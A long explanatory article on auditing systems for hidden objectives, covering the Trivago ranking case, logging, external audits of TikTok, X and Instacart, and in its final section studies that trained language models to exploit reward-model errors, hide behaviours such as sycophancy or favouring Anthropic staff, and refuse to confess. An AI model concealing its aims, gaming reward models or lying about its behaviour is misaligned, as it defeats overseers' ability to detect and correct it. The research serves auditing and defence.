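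He was less comfortable with the word "tiebreaker", because the fee could outweigh a 10% difference in price. Many offers had nearly the same price, but in 20.7% of listings the top offer cost over 5% more than the cheapest, and in 11.3% it cost over 10% more.

### The figures both sides accepted

The experts agreed on several simple counts that did not require either method:

- In 66.8% of listings, the top offer was more expensive than at least one other offer.
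- Where the top offer was not the cheapest, it had a higher CPC than the cheapest offer 95.9% of the time.
- In 56% of listings, the top offer had the highest CPC of all.

These counts rule out the two simplest objectives: always putting the cheapest offer on top (ruled out by the first figure) and always choosing the offer with the highest fee (ruled out by the last).

They also support an argument that Parkes himself accepted. The score fell as price rose, so a more expensive offer could win only if another input made up the difference. That input was usually the CPC, because price and CPC had the most influence on the score. Parkes told the court that nobody needed "all of the fancy analysis" to see this. The priority modifier was the leading explanation in only 2% to 8% of listings, depending on the city and date.

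None of the nine questions put to the experts covered how often the top offer had the highest gain. As in the earlier three-offer example, a site that maximises only revenue can still pass over an offer with a high fee, so the 56% figure does not rule out revenue as the sole objective. Comparing each winner's gain with the gains of the offers it beat would have been a better test. If offers with lower gain had often won because they were cheaper, that would have been evidence that the score gave price some weight of its own.

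The data also included offers that Trivago had removed for failing to meet its minimum CPC or minimum gain, but did not mark them. In some of the listings behind the 66.8% figure, therefore, the composite score ranked a more expensive offer above a cheaper one that was also on the site, while in others the cheaper offer may never have reached the site. If the minimum CPC was the same for every offer in a listing, any cheap offer it removed must also have had a lower CPC than the winner, which would raise the 95.9% figure. Both effects favour higher fees, so the flaw did not weaken the ACCC's case, but an engineer trying to correct the ranking would need to know which effect was responsible.

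### Could a high fee be a sign of quality?

Trivago also argued that a high bid was itself evidence of a good offer, which would make the fee a proxy for quality. Booking sites pay for every click, so they can afford to bid more when more clicks turn into bookings, and travellers may book more readily when an offer includes breakfast or free cancellation.

Parkes looked for evidence of this on the live site in July and August 2019. He found 85 listings in which the top offer cost at least 1% more than the cheapest one displayed, and compared the two offers on free cancellation, bed size, free Wi-Fi, payment at the hotel and free breakfast. The offers differed on at least one of these features in 87% of the listings, and the statistically significant differences favoured the top offer. The algorithm used none of these features, so Parkes concluded that the bids must be conveying the information.

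Bajanov accepted the statistics but not the conclusion, because neither expert knew how booking sites decided what to bid. The judge agreed, and added that Parkes had not put a value on the features, so the comparison could not show whether they were worth the higher price, and that it left out the offers Trivago had filtered. Patrick Smith, an economist called by Trivago, used theory to support the argument but had not tested it on data. His own account included another reason for a high bid: the booking site makes a larger margin on each sale, which does not benefit the traveller.

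If Trivago had logged each offer's features along with its price and CPC, the experts could have tested the theory by checking whether bids rose with quality among offers at the same price. They would still have needed the booking sites' records to separate the effect of quality from the effect of margins.

The logs could similarly show that the "landing page score" behind the priority modifier affected the ranking, but not what the score measured. The judge had refused to take Trivago's word about the score, and Parkes said that his own conclusions about it were "contingent" on the company's statements. The judge also noted that even if the score did measure the quality of a booking site's page, a well-designed page does not make the hotel offer any better.

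### Why the court did not have to choose

The ACCC only had to show that some of Trivago's top offers were neither the cheapest nor better in some other way. The judge inferred that there were such offers, because many top offers were not the cheapest and the algorithm ignored every other feature of the accommodation. That inference did not depend on whether the CPC had 34% or 59% of the importance.

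Trivago appealed, arguing that the ACCC had accused it of selecting top offers "primarily" by CPC and had not proved this, because both experts found that price had the largest effect on the score. Three judges of the Federal Court of Australia dismissed the appeal in November 2020 in *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission*. They pointed out that the ACCC had also made the weaker allegation that the algorithm gave CPC significant weight. They read "primarily" to refer to cases where the top offer was not the cheapest, and Parkes agreed that differences in CPC best explained the choice in those cases. In any event, the ACCC did not have to prove the "primarily" allegation to show that Trivago had misled people.

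Trivago also called Bajanov's boosting model irrelevant because it examined results instead of the algorithm. The appeal judges replied that Trivago had given no convincing reason why a court could not infer how an algorithm works from its outcomes. This gives only limited support to regulators who have logs but no code, because the court also had evidence from the code, and Trivago's own expert agreed with the most important inference. The judges also said that Trivago had not given Parkes all the information he needed to analyse the algorithm fully.

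### The penalty

In April 2022 the judge ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million and, for five years, not to repeat the claim about its top offers where it was untrue. Trivago had proposed a penalty of up to $15 million, and the ACCC had asked for at least $90 million. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022) used two figures as yardsticks, the extra fees Trivago had earned and the extra money travellers had paid. (All amounts are in Australian dollars.)

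Trivago could calculate the fees from its own records. Outside the site's map view, travellers clicked about 53.9 million times on top offers that were not the cheapest, and Trivago earned about $92 million from those clicks, or about $1.71 per click. If the travellers had clicked on the cheapest offers instead, Trivago would have earned at least $53 million less, which leaves at most 72 cents per click. When the ACCC announced the penalty, it said that Trivago had received about $58 million from these clicks, but in the judgment $58 million is the higher estimate of the extra fees.

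Travellers' losses were harder to calculate, because Trivago knew about bookings only when a booking site reported them. On the sites that reported them, 2.96% of clicks led to a booking. From the available data, the two sides estimated that travellers had paid about $37 million more than the cheapest offers would have cost. The judge reduced this to about $30 million to allow for cancellations, using refund records from the Expedia group.

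Both figures depend on what travellers would have done if they had known that the top offer was not the cheapest. The judge inferred that nearly all of them would have chosen the cheapest offer at the same hotel. This inference is reasonable if the rooms were equivalent, but Trivago's data could not show exactly which room type or amenities each offer included.

The records established little about anyone's motives. The judge found that Trivago had intentionally designed the algorithm to work as it did, in the sense that its behaviour was not accidental. He did not decide what the company's managers had been thinking, and he doubted that the ACCC had enough evidence to prove its claims about their thinking.

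### What a log needs to contain

The gaps in the Trivago evidence suggest what a log should record each time a system makes a choice.

| Record | What it allows an auditor to do |
|---|---|
| Every option considered, and why any were removed | Separate the effect of a filter from the effect of the score |
| The inputs as they stood at that moment | Distinguish an aim from an error caused by old data |
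| The score of each option | Check that the stated formula produces the actual ranking |
| The version of the model, weights and settings | Avoid treating two different systems as one |
| Any experiment the user was part of, and in which group | Compare versions on similar users |
| The probability of choosing each option | Estimate how a different policy would have performed |
| Later events, such as clicks, bookings and refunds | Measure the results for users and for the company |

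When the system received an input can matter as much as the input's value. To keep the site fast, Trivago stored the prices it received from booking sites for up to four hours. When a traveller clicked on "More Deals", Trivago requested new prices, so a cheaper offer could appear that was not in the data the algorithm used to select the top offer. An auditor would need a log of the stored prices to tell whether the top offer was more expensive because of this delay or because the algorithm favoured higher fees.

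The entries must also be linked to one another. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes AI agents deployed to check the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product. The agents' software logged the tools they used, but an internal audit found that nobody could trace those entries to decisions about particular applicants. The agents had also been using an outdated policy document and were asking some customers for checks that were no longer required. A record of the model version alone would not have revealed this, because the fault was in a document the model consulted. This is a single deployment described by the consultants who worked on it, but both problems could occur in any system that makes one decision in several steps.

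### Estimating the results of a policy that nobody used

Suppose an auditor wants to know how many bookings a hotel site would have had if it had always put the cheapest offer on top. Comparing the booking rates with and without the cheapest offer on top can be misleading if the site tends to put that offer on top for people who are more likely to book anyway.

This example uses invented records of 1,000 searches for rooms with two offers each. The site shows the cheaper offer with a probability of 80% when people search for a room tonight, and 20% when they search for next month.

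| Search | Times cheap offer shown | Bookings | Times expensive offer shown | Bookings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonight | 400 | 40 | 100 | 8 |
| Next month | 100 | 4 | 400 | 8 |

In a simple comparison, 44 of the 500 searches that showed the cheap offer ended in a booking (8.8%), compared with 16 of the 500 that showed the expensive one (3.2%). Most of that gap arises because people who need a room tonight book more often, and the site mostly showed them the cheap offer.

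The inverse-propensity estimator corrects for this by giving more weight to choices that the site rarely made. For n recorded searches, the estimated value of a different policy is

(1/n) × Σ yᵢ × π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / q(aᵢ|xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the search and its available offers, aᵢ is the offer the site showed, and yᵢ is the result, here 1 for a booking and 0 otherwise. The probability that the site would show that offer is q, and the probability under the policy the auditor wants to assess is π.

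If a policy always shows the cheap offer, π is 1 for the cheap offer and 0 for the expensive one. Each booking of a cheap room for tonight therefore counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25 bookings, and each one for next month counts as 1/0.2, or 5. The total is 40 × 1.25 + 4 × 5 = 70 bookings per 1,000 searches, or 7%. The same calculation for always showing the expensive offer gives 5%, so the real advantage of the cheap offer is 2 percentage points rather than 5.6.

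This gives the auditor a value for each policy but does not reveal the site's objective. The site's actual booking rate was 6%, below the 7% estimated for always showing the cheap offer, which is evidence against the claim that it maximises bookings. The site might be seeking higher fees, favouring a business partner or running an experiment, and the estimate would be 7% in every case. The auditor also chooses what y measures. If y measured fees instead of bookings, the auditor could use the same records to estimate how much each policy earns, but the policy that earns the most in fees may also be the best on some other measure that its designers cared about.

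The method works only if the site sometimes made the choices that the other policy would make. Trivago always put the offer with the highest score on top, so the probability was 1 for that offer and 0 for the rest. When the cheapest offer did not have the highest score, there was no record of how travellers would have responded to seeing it on top, and no weighting could supply one. Very small probabilities also make the estimate unstable. If the site shows an offer on top only 1% of the time, each booking of that offer counts as 100, so one booking in 1,000 searches moves the estimate by 10 percentage points.

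Experiments can provide the missing variety. Trivago's Chief Data Officer told the court that staff discussed planned A/B tests (randomised trials on live users) at monthly compliance meetings. If one version had given fees less weight, a random group of users would have seen the cheapest offer on top more often. With a log of who was in which group, the experts could then have measured how travellers responded, and the judge would not have had to infer it.

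### Would the AI Act's logs have been enough?

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for the systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12(1), as Guda and colleagues quote it, these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. Article 12(2) ties the events to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the organisation that uses it monitor its operation. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of organisations that use the system.

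These duties would not have applied to Trivago even if the Act had been in force in Australia, because comparing hotel prices is not one of the Act's high-risk uses. Even if they had applied, a traveller paying $10 too much for a room would hardly count as a risk under Article 12, which refers to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 12 also does not require a record of rejected options, scores or probabilities. It lists minimum log contents, including the times of each use and the database searched, only for remote biometric identification.

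A company could therefore argue that it complied by logging each search, the offers it displayed, their prices and the software version. Those records would have shown that Trivago's top offer was often not the cheapest on the page. They would not have included the cheaper offers that Trivago removed, or the fees used to calculate the 95.9% figure and the estimate of extra revenue. With only those records as evidence, Trivago could also more easily have argued that its more expensive top offers had better features, because the experts relied on access to the algorithm to show that it ignored those features.

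Six months is also a short time to keep logs for litigation. The ACCC sued in August 2018, and Bajanov's first report is dated May 2019. A company that deleted its logs after exactly six months would have lost the December and January data before the case began. Trivago would have had good reason to keep its records, because it knew of the ACCC's interest by then. Its lawyers had written to the regulator in September 2017. A regulator that began asking questions only when it sued might have found no logs from those two dates.

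## Testing feeds and prices from outside

A consumer group cannot demand a company's logs, and a regulator may find that the company has already deleted them. Both can still test a system by using it as its customers do. But two people can see different posts or prices for many reasons, so each type of test holds some of them fixed.

| Design | What it holds fixed | What it measures | What it can tell apart |
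|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted accounts | Everything about the account except one attribute | Differences in what the accounts receive | A system that responds to the attribute and one that ignores it |
| Volunteers who check at the same time | The product, the shop and the moment | Differences in the prices people see | One price for everybody and several prices |
| Ranked and chronological feeds for the same person | The user and the accounts they follow | What the ranking adds and removes | Ranking for engagement and ranking for what users say they want, where the two disagree |
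| Users assigned to feeds at random | On average, everything about the users | Later behaviour and opinions | Effects of the ranking and differences that users brought with them |

### Scripted accounts

Economists tested employers this way before anyone tested feeds. *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, by Cen and Alur, describes a 2004 study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks on average than those with African-American-sounding names. The résumés were otherwise identical, so employers were responding to the names, whatever their reasons.

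Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, applied the same idea to a video feed:

1. Each week they created 21 TikTok accounts, each with its own phone, a stated age of 22 to 24 and an apparent location in New York, Texas or Georgia.
2. For one day, most accounts watched up to 400 videos from channels that supported one party. The researchers had matched the two parties' channels on followers and likes. A neutral group skipped this step.
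3. For six days, each account watched up to 1,200 videos that TikTok recommended.
4. Three language models classified the politics of every recommended video that had an English transcript, and the majority decided.

Over 27 weeks, 323 of 567 attempted runs succeeded. They produced about 284,000 recommendations, and 26% of these had transcripts. Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content that agreed with their side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side, most of it attacking Democrats.

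These results would refute a claim that TikTok treated the two kinds of account symmetrically. They don't reveal TikTok's objective, because a feed that maximises engagement would also lean Republican if Republican videos held people's attention better. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this explanation with 48 models in which recommendations depended only on public metrics such as likes, comments, plays and followers. The real skew was substantially larger than these models predicted.

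That is good evidence against ranking by public popularity, but TikTok also has engagement data that outsiders cannot see, and leaving it out could make the unexplained skew look too large. The public play and like counts are also partly a product of TikTok's own recommendations. If TikTok had been promoting Republican videos for some other reason, the promotion would have raised their play counts, and part of its effect would have been counted as engagement in the models. That would make the unexplained skew look too small.

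Eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to elected officials, while the Republican ones tended to belong to independent creators. TikTok may have been responding partly to this difference as well as to party, and Ibrahim and colleagues say they cannot determine the mechanism from their data.

### Two feeds for the same person

Real users have tastes and friends that scripted accounts lack, which makes it hard to separate the platform's choices from the user's own. For example, studies found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had earlier suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading them there.

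*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; final version in *PNAS Nexus*, 2025) compared two feeds for each user. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 users of Twitter, now called X. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and covered the page so they couldn't see them yet. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

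The researchers averaged the answers for each feed and divided the difference by the standard deviation (SD) of the answers for the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's opinion of the other side afterwards | −0.17 SD |
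| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

The researchers already knew that Twitter ranked for engagement. In April 2023, its algorithm was predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. If nobody had known this and Twitter had claimed to rank tweets by what users wanted to see, the result for all tweets would have slightly supported the claim. The result for political tweets would have counted against it, because for those tweets users preferred a feed that put the newest first.

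Milli and colleagues cite Twitter's internal trials, in which the ranked feed increased the time people spent on the platform. The feed also showed people political tweets they would rather not see. Together, these findings look more like the result of optimising for engagement than of trying to give users what they wanted and predicting it badly. An auditor could not have distinguished these two objectives from clicks and replies alone, without asking users what they wanted.

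These findings don't show that Twitter designed its algorithm to spread anger, which could have increased simply because people engage with angry tweets. The effects of an objective are also hard to predict. Milli and colleagues expected the ranked feed to make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, reasoning that platforms choose rankings that bring people back. Readers did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. An auditor with the same expectation would have seen the added anger and wrongly ruled out retaining users as the objective.

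The researchers also used the answers to build a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of about 20 collected. It contained less anger and partisan content than the ranked feed, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Because the feed drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of them picked for engagement, it is a weak guide to how a whole platform would look if it ranked by stated preference.

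### Assigning users to feeds

A comparison at one moment cannot show what a feed does to people over time. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid X users in the United States to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. 4,965 people finished. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on political views.

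One reason seems to be that people kept following accounts they had found through the ranked feed. After the experiment, people who had switched to the ranked feed had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had stayed on the chronological one. A chronological feed is therefore not a neutral baseline for someone who has used the ranked one. The participants in Milli and colleagues' audit already used Twitter, so the audit probably understates how much the ranking had changed what they saw.

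About 800 participants also let a browser extension record the first 100 posts in both feeds. Posts in the ranked feed had 480% more likes than those in the chronological feed. The ranked feed's share of conservative posts was 2.9 percentage points higher and its share of liberal posts 1.0 point higher, while its share of posts from news organisations was 15.5 points lower.

X may have deliberately promoted conservative accounts, or ranking for engagement may have favoured them without anyone intending it. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company. That makes it less likely that Musk caused the whole effect, but the experiment cannot show whether the effect was deliberate.

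Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, suggest how engagement alone could produce a partisan difference. In September and October 2024, 715 X users donated their feeds and answered questions about their values, such as tradition or caring for others. X's ranked feed reorders posts from accounts the user follows and adds posts from other accounts. The researchers studied only posts from followed accounts, so they could compare the posts X promoted with others it could have promoted from the same accounts.

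For each user, they ranked 19 values by how important each was to the user and by how strongly the feed promoted posts expressing it, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical, and −1 that they were opposite. The average was −0.15, although the posts available from followed accounts had matched users' values fairly well, at 0.30. The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

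The proposed cause is replies. In X's published ranking code, a predicted reply can count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Democrats' likes and reposts matched their values, but their replies did not, perhaps because they were arguing with posts they disliked. X's algorithm would then show them more such posts. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The researchers had 961 engagement events to analyse, and only 6.8% were replies, which suggests about 65. They say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

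### Different prices for the same groceries

The natural baseline for a price is what other customers pay at the same moment, because a price, unlike a feed, has no chronological version. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), a joint study with Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union, made this comparison for the American grocery service Instacart. In each of five tests in September 2025, volunteers chose the same shop and added the same 18 to 20 products to their baskets at the same time. They sent in screenshots of the prices without buying anything. Of the 437 participants, 193 provided complete and correct records.

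*Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026), a presentation to a United Nations working group, covers a study of whether Instacart charges different people different amounts for the same items at the same store. Volunteers saw more than one price for 74% of the products, and for those products the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest. At a Safeway in Seattle, the same basket cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93. The results are convincing evidence that Instacart does charge people different amounts, because the study held the shop, the product and the time fixed.

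The cost to a family is less clear. Basket totals varied by about 7% on average, and Instacart puts a four-person household's groceries at $17,424 a year, which gives the study's estimate of a difference of about $1,200 a year. That is the difference between a household that always gets the most expensive basket and one that always gets the cheapest. If Instacart assigned prices at random, separately for each test, most households would get a mixture of higher and lower prices.

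Instacart replied that its tests were random, short and limited to 10 retail partners, and that they used no personal or demographic data. It also said that most customers saw the standard price, which the study's figures don't contradict. In Seattle, 62% of volunteers saw Wheat Thins crackers at $4.89, the highest of four prices. If that was the standard price, the test gave the other 38% a discount, but if the standard was $3.99, the test charged 92% of volunteers extra. Screenshots alone cannot show which price was the standard.

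At a Target in Saint Paul, Instacart showed nearly all the volunteers one of seven sets of prices for the whole basket. If it had chosen separately between two prices for each of 14 products and for each shopper, 16,384 sets would have been possible. So Instacart must have assigned prices in bundles, which fits its statement that it placed customers in test groups by product category and location.

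The tests could have served more than one aim. Instacart told the researchers that they helped retailers learn "what matters most to consumers and how to keep essential items affordable". On its website, it advertised its pricing software as a way to raise a shop's sales by 1% to 3% and the extra profit from each additional sale by 2% to 5%. A shop with either aim could run the same test, because both need to know how demand changes with price. The difference would appear afterwards, in whether the shop kept the most profitable price or the lowest one it could afford. Those decisions would be in the retailers' records, which volunteers' screenshots could not capture.

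The explanation for Target was different again. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added a charge for its own costs, and that it had been testing how much to add at the time. This acknowledgement comes closer to revealing an aim, but it came from Instacart's answer to a question, not from the price data.

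At a Safeway in Washington, every volunteer saw Heinz ketchup at $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59. Instacart may have been testing whether a bigger apparent discount sells more ketchup, or it may have varied the regular price before a promotion brought everyone down to $4.99. The study doesn't establish which, and nobody can repeat the tests to find out because Instacart said in December 2025 that it was ending the programme (Fortune, 2025).

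### How much evidence is enough?

Groundwork Collaborative found no statistically meaningful link between the prices people saw and their age, race, gender, income or use of Instacart. Whether this supports Instacart's claim of random assignment depends on how likely the study was to detect a link if one existed.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) propose treating every audit as a hypothesis test. For a system f, g(f) measures how far the system departs from a requirement, and the system complies when g(f) ≤ 0. The null hypothesis is that the system complies, and the auditor accepts it unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it. When the requirement is that the system does what the company says it does, the null hypothesis is that the system pursues its stated objective.

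The auditor then needs a decision rule, and two rates describe how good it is. The false positive rate is the probability of rejecting the claim when it is true, and the true positive rate is the probability of rejecting it when it is false. A low limit on the false positive rate protects an honest company much as a heavy burden of proof protects a defendant.

Suppose a grocery site says that it gives each shopper one of two prices at random, with equal chances. An auditor suspects that people with expensive phones get the higher price more often. She creates n scripted accounts that appear to use expensive phones and counts how many see the higher price. The claim implies a rate of p₀ = 0.5, and she wants to be able to detect a rate of p₁ = 0.6. She will accept a 5% chance of a false accusation and wants an 80% chance of catching a real difference. The usual approximation is

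n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. This gives about 153. Because she can only count whole accounts, she needs slightly more, and 158 is enough. If at least 90 of the 158 accounts see the higher price, she rejects the company's claim. An honest site would fail this test about 4.7% of the time, and a site with a true rate of 60% would fail it about 80.5% of the time. To detect a rate of 55% she would need over 600 accounts.

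The law could also put the burden of proof on the company. Cen and Alur show that this means swapping the hypotheses, so that the auditor presumes a breach until the evidence rejects it. If a breach means a rate of 60% or more, and the tolerated error is again 5%, the company clears itself only if 84 or fewer of the 158 accounts see the higher price. If 85 to 89 accounts see it, the site passes when the auditor presumes compliance but fails when the auditor presumes a breach.

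The presumption also affects how much data a company will release. A New York City law requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and its rules call for enough data to make the results "statistically significant". Cen and Alur point out that a test can reject a hypothesis with statistical significance but can never confirm one that way. Employers therefore have reason to release as little data as possible if the auditor presumes that the tool complies, and more if the auditor presumes a breach.

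The calculation assumes that the 158 results are independent. If the site assigned prices by city and all the accounts were in one city, the auditor would have one observation instead of 158. The groups at the Saint Paul Target show that this problem is real. The Instacart study also had only 193 usable records from five tests, and had to split them by age, race, gender and income. It recorded up to 20 prices per person, which gives more information than a single high or low result, but it could still have missed a small link between price and these traits.

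Testing many outcomes at once raises the risk of false accusations. Milli and colleagues tested 26. If there were no real effect on any of them and the tests were independent, a 5% false positive rate per test would produce at least one false alarm 74% of the time. They therefore also corrected for multiple tests, and their significant results remained significant. A regulator that repeats an audit every month faces the same problem, especially if each month's results influence what it tests next.

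Rejecting the grocery site's claim would show that prices depended on the phone, or on something associated with it, but not why the site's operators wanted them to.

### When the user, the feed or the test changes

Personalisation limits how far these results apply. Ibrahim and colleagues' accounts were at most a week old, so their findings apply to new TikTok users. Someone who has used the app for five years may get quite different recommendations. Volunteers' accounts have real histories, but people who install a researcher's browser extension are not typical users. In Milli and colleagues' sample, 53% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a 2020 national survey.

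Testers also change a feed by using it, because the platform learns from what they watch. Giving every account the same script keeps the comparison fair but removes any effect that depends on people behaving differently. If Epstein and colleagues are right that angry replies lead X to show Democrats more of what they dislike, scripted accounts that never reply would miss this effect. An auditor could write a script that argues with opponents, but would need to know how often real users do so.

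A platform can also change during a test. Gauthier and colleagues warn that X could have altered its algorithm during their experiment without their knowledge. TikTok stepped up its detection of automated accounts after 11 November 2024, which ended Ibrahim and colleagues' data collection. A company that can recognise test accounts could also treat them differently. Researchers can protect a comparison from such changes by collecting both sides at the same time, but the result may not hold a month later. The three studies of Twitter and X cover February 2023, the summer of 2023 and the autumn of 2024, so they may describe three different algorithms.

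The hardest problem is that different objectives often lead to the same choices on ordinary posts and products. The auditor of an imaginary hotel site could change the commissions until two explanations predicted different results, but someone testing a real feed from outside has to find cases where the predictions already differ, as Milli and colleagues did with political tweets. To learn whether X favours conservative posts for reasons other than engagement, an auditor would need pairs of posts with different politics but the same predicted engagement, and only X has its engagement predictions. The auditor could publish matched posts from new accounts, but users would soon react differently to the two posts in a pair, and their predicted engagement would no longer match.

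## Looking for hidden objectives in language models

An auditor can ask a language model what it is trying to achieve, which is impossible with a hotel ranking or a news feed. The answer may be useful, but training shaped it along with everything else the model writes, and it may be false.

In other respects, a language model provides an auditor with less evidence. Trivago's system computed a score for every offer, and the experts could check which inputs raised it. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, and repeats the process. Those probabilities show how likely the model is to write something, not what the text is meant to achieve, so the auditor has no score like Trivago's to examine.

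Developers do score answers during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a separate "reward model" learns to imitate their judgements, and training adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers can then deploy the language model without the reward model. Any aims the language model has acquired are somewhere in its weights, which often number in the billions. Those aims may not match the training objective, as with the agent that ran past the coin.

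A hidden objective is an aim that a model pursues but that is not in its stated specification. A travel assistant would have one if its maker promised impartial advice but the model favoured hotels that paid commission. Methods for finding such objectives are hard to test on ordinary models, because nobody knows what hidden objectives, if any, those models have. Researchers have therefore trained models with known hidden objectives and asked others to find them.

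### A model trained to please its graders

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game of this kind. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, invented 52 errors that reward models might make. One was that reward models give high scores to recipes containing chocolate, even for an omelette. The researchers then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku in three ways:

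- They trained it on documents, written by a language model, that described the 52 errors as real.
- They trained it to exploit 47 of the errors.
- They trained it never to admit why it behaved like this, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

Anthropic trained the model to exploit 47 reward-model errors and held back five others as a test. If the model had only learned 47 separate habits, it would have had no reason to show the other five. It did exploit errors it had not been trained to exploit, and the behaviours had nothing in common except the claim that reward models rate them highly. Anthropic concluded that the model's objective was to get high scores from reward models. A model that copied whatever it had read that reward models rate highly, without regard to any score, might pass the same test, but few auditors would need to distinguish the two.

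Four teams who knew nothing about this training then investigated the model. They could explore freely at first. Anthropic later told them about one of the 52 behaviours and asked them to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason.

The teams chatted with the model and collected its many quirks. They asked it to rate its own personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the opening words of its answers, a technique called prefilling. When the opening looked like private notes about what not to mention, the model sometimes continued with a reminder to avoid mentioning reward models. Some teams used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into "features" that each tend to be active for a recognisable topic.

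Three teams found the cause and the full list. The key step was finding the few training documents about reward models' errors. They could then read the list in those documents or prompt the model for everything it had learned on the subject. The fourth team failed and had no access to the training data.

The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and searched the features that became active until one led to the documents. Anthropic found the documents just as well by putting the same sentence into an ordinary semantic search of the training data, so the success is weaker evidence than it first seemed that the method can extract knowledge a model is concealing.

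The features were more useful for explaining a particular answer. A search of the training data for text similar to a chocolate omelette recipe returned only other recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe concerned reward models' errors. The researchers switched those features on and off and established that they caused the model to add the chocolate. This is stronger evidence than showing that an objective fits a set of outputs well, because it tests whether a suspected cause produces the behaviour.

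Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams and one model, and notes that a real model's training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains everything. The teams also knew that something was wrong with the model and had an example of it from Anthropic, advantages that a regulator would lack.

### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an AI agent that could repeat the investigation many times. The researchers gave each version of the language model Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some were obvious, such as flattering the user, while others appeared only in certain conversations, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

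For each behaviour, the researchers trained two models on 40,000 documents that described it and two on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained all four models not to confess. One model in each pair learned only from replies with the confessions removed, while the other was also penalised for the original confessions. Adding the penalty was more effective.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could chat with the target and usually had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another model counted the run as a success if any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of target and tool.

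| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the target to continue, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| The target writing the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without the help | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
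| Adjusting the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box tools. One target model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this, because the investigator had no reason to pose as an Anthropic employee. One of the three tools made the target write the user's side of the conversation, and the target invented users who worked at Anthropic. This led the investigator to compare how the target treated people from different companies, which revealed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

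The success rate depended heavily on how the target had been trained. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% for models trained on demonstrations and given the stronger training. On the second group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

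Tools that read or changed the target's internal activity raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by nearly four points on models with stronger training. One reason is that a small AI agent may fail to use a good clue. When investigating a model that cheated on programming tests, the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, even though the model's internal features pointed to competitive programming.

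### Why the two studies do not conflict

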